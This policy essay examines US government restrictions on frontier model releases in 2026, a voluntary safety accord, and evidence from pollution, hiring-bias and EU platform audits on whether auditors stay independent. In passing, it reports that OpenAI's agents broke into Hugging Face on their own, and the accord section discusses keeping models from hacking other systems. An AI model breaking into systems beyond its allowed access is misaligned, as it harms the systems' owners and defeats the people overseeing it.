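The next restriction, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, began before the model was on sale. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go to a short list of partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

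An unnamed source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording is softer than Altman's, since a company can share a list without asking anyone to approve it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", arguing that it kept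 the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer the testers' questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed this account, telling Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's public statement, a week earlier, that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5. But the two cases differ legally, because an order had blocked Anthropic, whereas no public record shows an order against OpenAI. The official could be right that OpenAI was free to launch, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank,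 says the export controls sent developers "a clear message" about how voluntary the government's programme was.

The government may not have caused the whole 13-day delay. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. But it wrote that tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Without the government's request, OpenAI might have released the model to everyone on 26 June, or held a shorter preview with partners of its own choosing.

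### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

Both companies had previously decided who would get early access to their strongest models. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was taking over that decision. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future early releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official again replied that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

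One of CNBC's sources connected this control to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities that the White House announced on 14 July. That connection is doubtful, because the executive order covers the clearinghouse and the review of new models in separate sections, and the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) concluded that the announcement did not affect the model review. The broader report is more plausible, because the order provides for officials to help choose trusted partners. It uses the word "collaborate", and the dispute is about whether officials can in practice refuse a company's choice.

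A published framework could have settled this. The 60-day deadline fell on 1 August, and three days later the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Officials finalised the framework that month, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to become trusted partners, but that people outside the administration did not know how the administration chose them.

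Keeping some of the framework secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them. But publishing the time limits, the standard for choosing partners or the way to contest a decision would not help anyone cheat.

In September, the government also began to control who could test new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review. Its unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials wanted to secure American systems first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri reported that Britain's AI Security Institute regained access after 17 days. The institute has a record of finding jailbreaks, so the request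 kept new models from some of the people most likely to find a fault.

The table gives the length of each restriction.

| Restriction | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos for selected organisations only | Anthropic | 63 days until the public got a model of the same class |
| Fable 5 offline | Commerce Department, by an order on foreign users that Anthropic could obey only by cutting off everyone | 19 days |
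| Mythos 5 offline | The same | 14 days until some American partners got it back |
| GPT-5.6 for approved customers only | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days |
| No new models for British government testers | OpenAI and Anthropic, at the White House's request | 17 days |

The government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were much shorter than the two months that a Chinese filing takes on average, according to Beijing officials. But a Chinese company can plan for a filing. Anthropic's customers had been using Fable 5 for three days when it went offline without warning, and nobody could tell them when it would return. Nineteen days offline can do more harm than a 19-day wait before launch if businesses already rely on the product.

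### The September accord and its deadlines

By the autumn, public concern had moved from what hackers might do with new models to what the models had done on their own, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories.

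Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan. Each company would:

- adopt controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended);
- give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems;
- have outsiders assess its safety measures;
- have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on those measures.

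The accord gave no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some 65 days later, on 3 December. Semafor first reported them from an unnamed official, but the White House published the list that evening, so they no longer rest on an anonymous source. Stan sets out what each company agreed to do:

| What the company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
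| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a deadline risks criticism but not a fine.

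The commitments also don't specify the scope of the audit. A company would meet the December deadline whether its auditor spent three months inspecting unreleased models and interviewing engineers or one afternoon reading its safety policy. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor who started promptly might have no standard to check those controls against.

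Auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026 and receive the report in 2028. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would set both the scope and timing of the compliance audit.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". It could become more than that if the auditors publish useful findings or Congress turns the commitments into law, though Trump opposed federal legislation at the time. Duball calls the accord a stopgap.

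The companies are under pressure even without penalties, because they know the government can use export controls against a company's models at short notice. That may persuade them to hire auditors on time, but it doesn't establish what a good audit would look like.

### Published rules or official discretion

Sexton argues for a statute on the grounds that officials already have a veto in practice, and the record strongly supports that claim. Ten days after an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government cut off access to Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By 15 June, Insurance Journal (2026) was reporting that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime.

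The companies' statements also support part of Sexton's argument. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked only for "a repeatable process", which need not be a law.

While Fable 5 was still offline, Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed private examiners, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government and Anthropic were in a public standoff with "no neutral way to settle it". The Great American AI Act, then a discussion draft, would have provided one by having a licensed examiner test the model. If the examiner found it too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it. In the Fable 5 case, a judge could have required the government to answer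 whether Haiku 4.5 produced the same code.

But a testing law would not necessarily have meant less delay. A provisional emergency order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic would normally have had a chance to respond first, but not if officials thought the danger too urgent. Approval before release might not have prevented the suspension either, because Fable 5 had been through government testing and the Amazon report reached senior officials only after the model's launch. A licence would have protected Anthropic only if the law also made it hard to suspend an approved model. The MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise what the administration already does, would need the same protection.

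Opponents of mandates can read the same events as a sign of how officials would use a legal veto. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the administration was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to CNBC.

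Opponents of mandatory testing have good evidence that officials can act hastily and explain little. The government suspended Fable 5 over abilities that, by Anthropic's tests, many other models shared, but took no action against GPT-5.5. It then kept its framework secret. Opponents can fairly ask why the same officials would be more careful if Congress gave them a stronger power.

The evidence that officials singled out Anthropic is weaker. The Pentagon's blacklisting of the company gives some reason for suspicion, but the White House restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, receiving a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. That could reflect favouritism, or officials may have learned from the Fable 5 episode that intervening early is less disruptive.

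The events also count against the opponents' prediction that officials who fear blame will delay products for too long. Trump rejected one draft of the executive order because it might slow American companies, and the final version cut the review period by two-thirds. Officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in under three weeks. Pressure from customers, companies and Chinese competition seems to have countered the fear of blame, at least for these two famous products. If officials held back a small developer's model, far fewer people would complain.

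The officials who made these decisions also had no published criteria and no hearing to prepare for. Their decisions are better evidence about a broad, vaguely worded veto than about one that requires written findings and a judge's agreement. Opponents who fear a broad veto have reason to oppose the present arrangement too. Many of them favour voluntary testing, but GPT-5.6's restriction grew out of a voluntary programme. Rejecting a testing mandate would not be enough to keep officials from delaying releases. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against models already on sale, and perhaps stop the White House from asking for delays that companies feel unable to refuse.

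## Whether auditors stay independent and whether audits change conduct

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can respond to a critical report by hiring a different one the next year. Auditors can see which of their competitors keep getting work, so the company can put pressure on them without making threats. Most proposals for auditing AI companies leave the choice and the payment to the company.

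Economists have tested an alternative in which the company controls neither, in an experiment on factory pollution in India. Outsiders could measure the pollution themselves and compare it with the auditors' reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Auditors visit a plant in three seasons of the year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plants hired and paid the auditors. The safeguards were that auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

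*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all thought audit results were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

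1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen, but not where.
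4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those plants without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed the plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Many auditors seem to have made up a number that would pass without attracting attention.

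Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The plants' emissions also fell by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, their estimate of the effect fell by a third to a half.

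Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. More honest audits changed conduct at the plants that were likely to face these penalties.

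The researchers could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not tested it separately. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, so the new one did not increase participation.

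Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits a plant. The new rules also kept the checks on auditors' work, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

### How the AI proposals compare

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has few of these features, since developers would choose their own auditors and verification organizations. The government could order extra assessments, which might work as a back-check, but auditors in Gujarat knew that someone would repeat about a fifth of their readings. The bill relies more on the threat of withdrawing a licence. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat under the old system. It did not keep them honest, presumably because hardly anyone checked their work.

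The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could supply the missing back-checks if it also repeated some of the auditors' tests. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on a developer for work. None of these proposals has an obvious counterpart to Gujarat's accuracy bonus.

Refusing payment does not make an examiner fully independent either. METR took no fee for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission to be there. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time, and an examiner that built its reputation on unusual access might be reluctant to risk it.

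AI auditors may also depend more on each client than auditors in Gujarat did. A single audit team there could take on 15 plants a year, so it could withstand losing one. Under the FRONTIER Act, only about five companies would have to hire a verification organization. An organization that worked for two of them could lose half its income if one left.

Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in such a concentrated market might guard their reputations more carefully, but that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit audits of AI companies, because a new examiner may need weeks to understand their systems.

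A second team could back-check many AI tests if the developer kept a copy of the exact model the auditor examined. Suppose an audit rests on 100 test results, and the second team repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If the auditor had falsified ten results, the team would have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of them. The chance would fall to 20% if the auditor had falsified only the most important result. A regulator should therefore always repeat the most important tests and choose the others at random.

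Judgements are harder to check than measurements. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A second opinion would still be useful, but a regulator could not fairly base an auditor's pay on whether the two experts agreed.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its audit law for hiring software, in July 2023 after two postponements. An employer that uses such software must get a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results and notify applicants, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). None of these duties requires an employer to stop using software that does badly, though a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination. *Auditing Work* (2024) explains that employers hire the auditors themselves.

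For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants, fewer than 5% in each case. The students could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software is covered, so one with no posted audit might have decided that its software was not, or might not use that kind of software at all.

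The posted audits do not help applicants much. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find and had only 44 by early November 2024. *Local Law 144 statistics*, an online guide, reports that three firms produced over half of the published audits.

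An honest audit under this law can also miss discrimination. The main measure is the "impact ratio", which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's official example appears to merge data from different jobs and different employers. The invented figures below show how merging data could hide a problem.

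| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office administrator | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs merged | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 1.0 |

The software favours men for one job and women for the other, but the merged figures look fair. The city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two auditors could thus examine the same product quite differently.

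Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17, according to the same online guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

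Most of these failures would have happened even if every auditor had been honest. If a law covered only a handful of AI developers, regulators should have less trouble than New York did identifying who is covered. But the law would run into New York's other problems if it didn't define what auditors could access or if nobody acted on the results.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

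The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Companies choose and pay the auditors, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and no auditor can serve more than ten years in a row. A company that receives recommendations has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it will not.

Platforms have published these audits since late 2024. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each legal duty, so a company can do well on most and badly on a few. It is hard to tell whether the audits have changed the platforms, because the European Commission can also investigate and fine them. A platform that redesigns a feature after an audit may be responding to the Commission instead. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects using a comparison group like Gujarat's.

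On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The extra duties that come with designation begin in January 2027, so the first audit may not appear until early 2028.

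It is less clear whether the audit will cover ordinary conversations without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it does not, an auditor could review how ChatGPT selects news sources and leave out how it responds to a suicidal teenager.

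The DSA also lets approved outside researchers request a company's internal data to study risks to the public and judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. This check is less systematic than a random back-check, but the researchers do not depend on OpenAI for their fees. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

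### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, warned in 2022 about "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a doubtful product look trustworthy. If an AI company bought a superficial audit and then advertised its chatbot as independently audited, customers might trust the chatbot more than they would have without an audit, which would leave them worse off. The audits that six American companies have promised to arrange by 31 December carry this risk because their scope has not been decided.

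The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter limits on large technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits can strengthen the industry's power to define what counts as a problem, leave much of the work to outsiders with few resources, and distract from stronger measures. For example, an auditor might help a company make emotion-detecting software equally accurate for men and women, when the better question is whether employers should use it at all.

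Defenders of audits reply that audits work when the law specifies the auditor's access, the standard and the penalties. New York's experience supports this view, because the city's law was weak on all three and seems to have achieved little. But Gujarat had numerical pollution limits, auditors who could enter the plants, and a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's electricity. Its audits were still unreliable until the state also changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. An AI law with excellent standards and large fines could fail for the same reason.

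Pollution in Gujarat fell once the reports became more accurate, which also counts against the view that audits are always too weak to change anything. This does not answer AI Now's objection about distraction, because pollution auditors don't consider whether the factory should exist, and AI auditors usually don't consider whether the product should exist either. Legislators who think a use of AI is unacceptable should ban it instead of ordering an audit.

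### Too few examiners

A shortage of examiners can make audits slower and worse. There seems to be no public count of people qualified to evaluate frontier models, but the government teams are small, with a little over 100 technical staff in Britain and 36 evaluators in the EU.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many examiners a mandate would need. The equivalent of two and a half people spent about eleven weeks on one question at one company, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. If five developers each had two audits a year, and each audit covered four dangers in this depth, the audits would take 1,120 weeks of work a year, or about 24 full-time examiners. If each developer instead released six models a year and each model needed the same audit, the work would take about 73 examiners.

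Guha and colleagues cite a cost of $300,000 a year for an engineer. At that rate, 24 examiners would cost about $7 million a year and 73 would cost about $22 million. CAISI's budget is $10 million. Reviews of small updates could be much shorter, which would lower these costs, but the estimates leave out computing power, managers and secure offices.

A queue can become very long even when a regulator has nearly enough staff. Suppose 30 models a year arrive at random times and one team reviews them one at a time. The average wait before a review starts is S × ρ ÷ [2(1 − ρ)], where S is the length of a review and ρ is the share of the year the team is busy.

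| Length of each review | Share of the year the team is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 58% | About 5 days |
| 1.5 weeks | 87% | About 5 weeks |
| 1.6 weeks | 92% | About 10 weeks |
| 2 weeks | More than the whole year | Keeps growing |

METR had about two weeks to test Claude Mythos 5.1. At that pace, one team could finish 26 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by four models each year. A second team would cut the average wait to about half a week. Real waits would probably be longer, because companies often release models soon after their rivals do.

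The table also shows why an overworked regulator would be tempted to do worse reviews. Cutting each one from a week and a half to a week would reduce the average wait from five weeks to five days. Developers would welcome the shorter wait, and perhaps nobody would notice what the testers had left out. Examiners who fell behind on periodic audits would feel the same pressure to rush them.

CAISI had done just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If that count began with the first testing agreements, the rate is about 23 a year, fewer than the 30 releases in this example. The comparison is rough because the evaluations probably varied a lot in length.

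CAISI can get some expertise from companies. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But such help can bring back the conflict of interest. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

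### Government testers and the White House

Government testers do not depend on developers for contracts, but they answer to politicians. In April 2026, the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, ABC News reports. Two unnamed former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

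Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an earlier report from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The earlier report also said that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

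Secrecy makes the critics' fear hard to test. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on what leading models could do. Some of those findings could help attackers, but if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its conclusions with their own tests, in the way that the engineers in Gujarat compared the auditors' readings with theirs.

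A central fund could reduce auditors' dependence on both companies and politicians. If the five largest developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the fee would be 0.1% of that revenue. The fund could pay private examiners, and a body outside the White House could assign them and repeat some of their tests. Hiring the examiners would be harder than raising the money, because developers want the same people and can usually pay them more.

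## Which developers and products a mandate should cover

A law covering only the five largest developers might require about two dozen examiners. Covering every chatbot would require far more, and many of the companies paying for audits would be small. Legislators can set the law's scope by the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured abilities, or how people use it.

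### Training computation

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Testing duties start at 10²⁵ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws all use a threshold of 10²⁶.

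The counts below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the first of them. The forecasts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which covers only notable models.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Models above it in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
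| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose models | At least 201 | |
| 10²⁵ | EU, testing duties | At least 33 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ | FRONTIER Act and three state laws | A few | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

A compute threshold can cover the wrong models even on the day it takes effect. Training Metabrain, a model from the oil company Saudi Aramco, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. If Aramco offered it in Europe, the EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, although GPT-4 took about twice as much computation to train. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was probably below the EU's threshold but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

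The EU can correct such mistakes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and that the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. But officials first have to notice models like o1-mini.

More efficient training makes the problem worse, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Inflection AI reported using 10²⁵ operations to train Inflection-2. It said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% as much computation as GPT-4. That would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and would put the newer model below the EU threshold even though it outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI doubts the lower figure and lists both models at 10²⁵.

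Suppose that a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today to be good enough at biology to help an amateur make a pathogen, and that better methods halve this number every year. In two years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. In five years, about 6 × 10²⁴ would be enough, which is below the European one too. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally dangerous models.

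As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford large training runs, and more unremarkable models pass a fixed compute threshold. A regulator interested only in the few most advanced models would then have to raise the threshold, whereas better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to account for both better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

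France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the existing threshold within months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. King wants them to be able to lower it too, which makes sense if nobody knows whether future progress will come from larger training runs or better methods.

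### Revenue, spending and measured ability

A regulator can check a company's accounts more easily than its training methods. But a test that requires both high revenue and high spending, like the FRONTIER Act's, excludes a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. A company following such a plan would not need an audit under the bill, however much it spent. King would close this gap by placing a company in the top tier if either its revenue or its spending were high.

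King also suggests counting a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department, even if its training took little computation. This could cover a small, efficient model like o1-mini.

However, a developer might then avoid running the benchmarks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that tying legal duties to dangerous abilities would discourage companies from looking for them. The government could reduce this problem by running the benchmarks itself on every model above a fairly low compute threshold, but it would still miss abilities it had no test for.

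### The way people use a system

Rules based on use cover far more companies, since a bank or a hospital can use AI in a sensitive way without training a model. The EU's postponed high-risk rules take this approach. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidance on hiring software. A program that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk. A program that only checks an advertisement for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk.

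Under the same draft, a general-purpose chatbot would be high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly useful and did not exclude high-risk uses. A company might therefore avoid the duties by stating in its instructions and marketing that the chatbot is not for hiring, even if some employers used it for hiring anyway.

HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until March 2025, shows how far such rules can reach. It would have required impact assessments when AI made decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They accept that a court might have rejected this hostile reading as absurd, but a cautious employer might not have wanted to test it in court.

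Even a very broad law on AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending could miss the dangers that most worry supporters of frontier audits. For example, it might not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody was using them to make such decisions.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before Ball joined the White House science office, think a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten frontier companies in the United States.

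They mainly argue that many dangers depend on how a company behaves. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and no test of a finished model would reveal either failure. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a very capable agent that contains little information about pathogens, and a weaker model that contains a lot. Each might pass its own biology test, but the agent could use information from the weaker model to plan an attack.

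Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools. If every new model needs a report, lawyers will argue about which of these changes create one. A company that must report on all its systems every six months has less to argue about, though it should still report a major new ability immediately. This approach therefore suits regular audits better than approval of each release.

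Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose bad decisions can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Financial regulators therefore watch the bank, while drug regulators examine each drug, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A chatbot is more like a financial product than a drug, since its developer can change it at any time.

A developer might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Such a scheme would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

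Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works less well for small firms. A company that spent $100 million a year on a specialised biology model would reach only a tenth of their threshold, but its model might be more useful to a terrorist than a general chatbot would be. They accept that a different approach may be needed if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the largest developers. If the number of smaller firms with such models is still manageable, they suggest a second set of rules. If it is not, they consider heavy investment in protecting infrastructure and restrictions on possessing or using powerful models, though they think such restrictions would threaten personal liberty. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

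Supporters of regulating only the largest developers argue that these companies need special attention because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to regulate them, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller developers. A legislature could add a short government test of smaller developers' models in a few dangerous fields, and require a full audit only if the result is worrying.

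### Open-weight and modified models

A small firm can also produce a dangerous model by adapting one that a larger developer has published. The larger developer can't recall or monitor the published copies, so testing before release matters more than for a closed model, and the tests should cover what other people could turn the model into. Before judging how dangerous it is, examiners should remove its refusals, train it further on specialist material, and connect it to tools.

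The freedom to modify open-weight models also makes them useful. Suppose a hospital adapts a model with eight billion parameters to summarise doctors' notes, training it on 10 million tokens of its own text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so this takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the hospital has used less than a millionth as much computation.

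A law that required an audit from everyone who modified a model would prevent many modifications. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each expect $50,000 of benefit from adapting a model, and that an audit costs $100,000. None would go ahead, even if 999 of the projects were harmless. The law would prevent about $50 million of benefits to stop one harmful project, whose owner might have ignored the law anyway.

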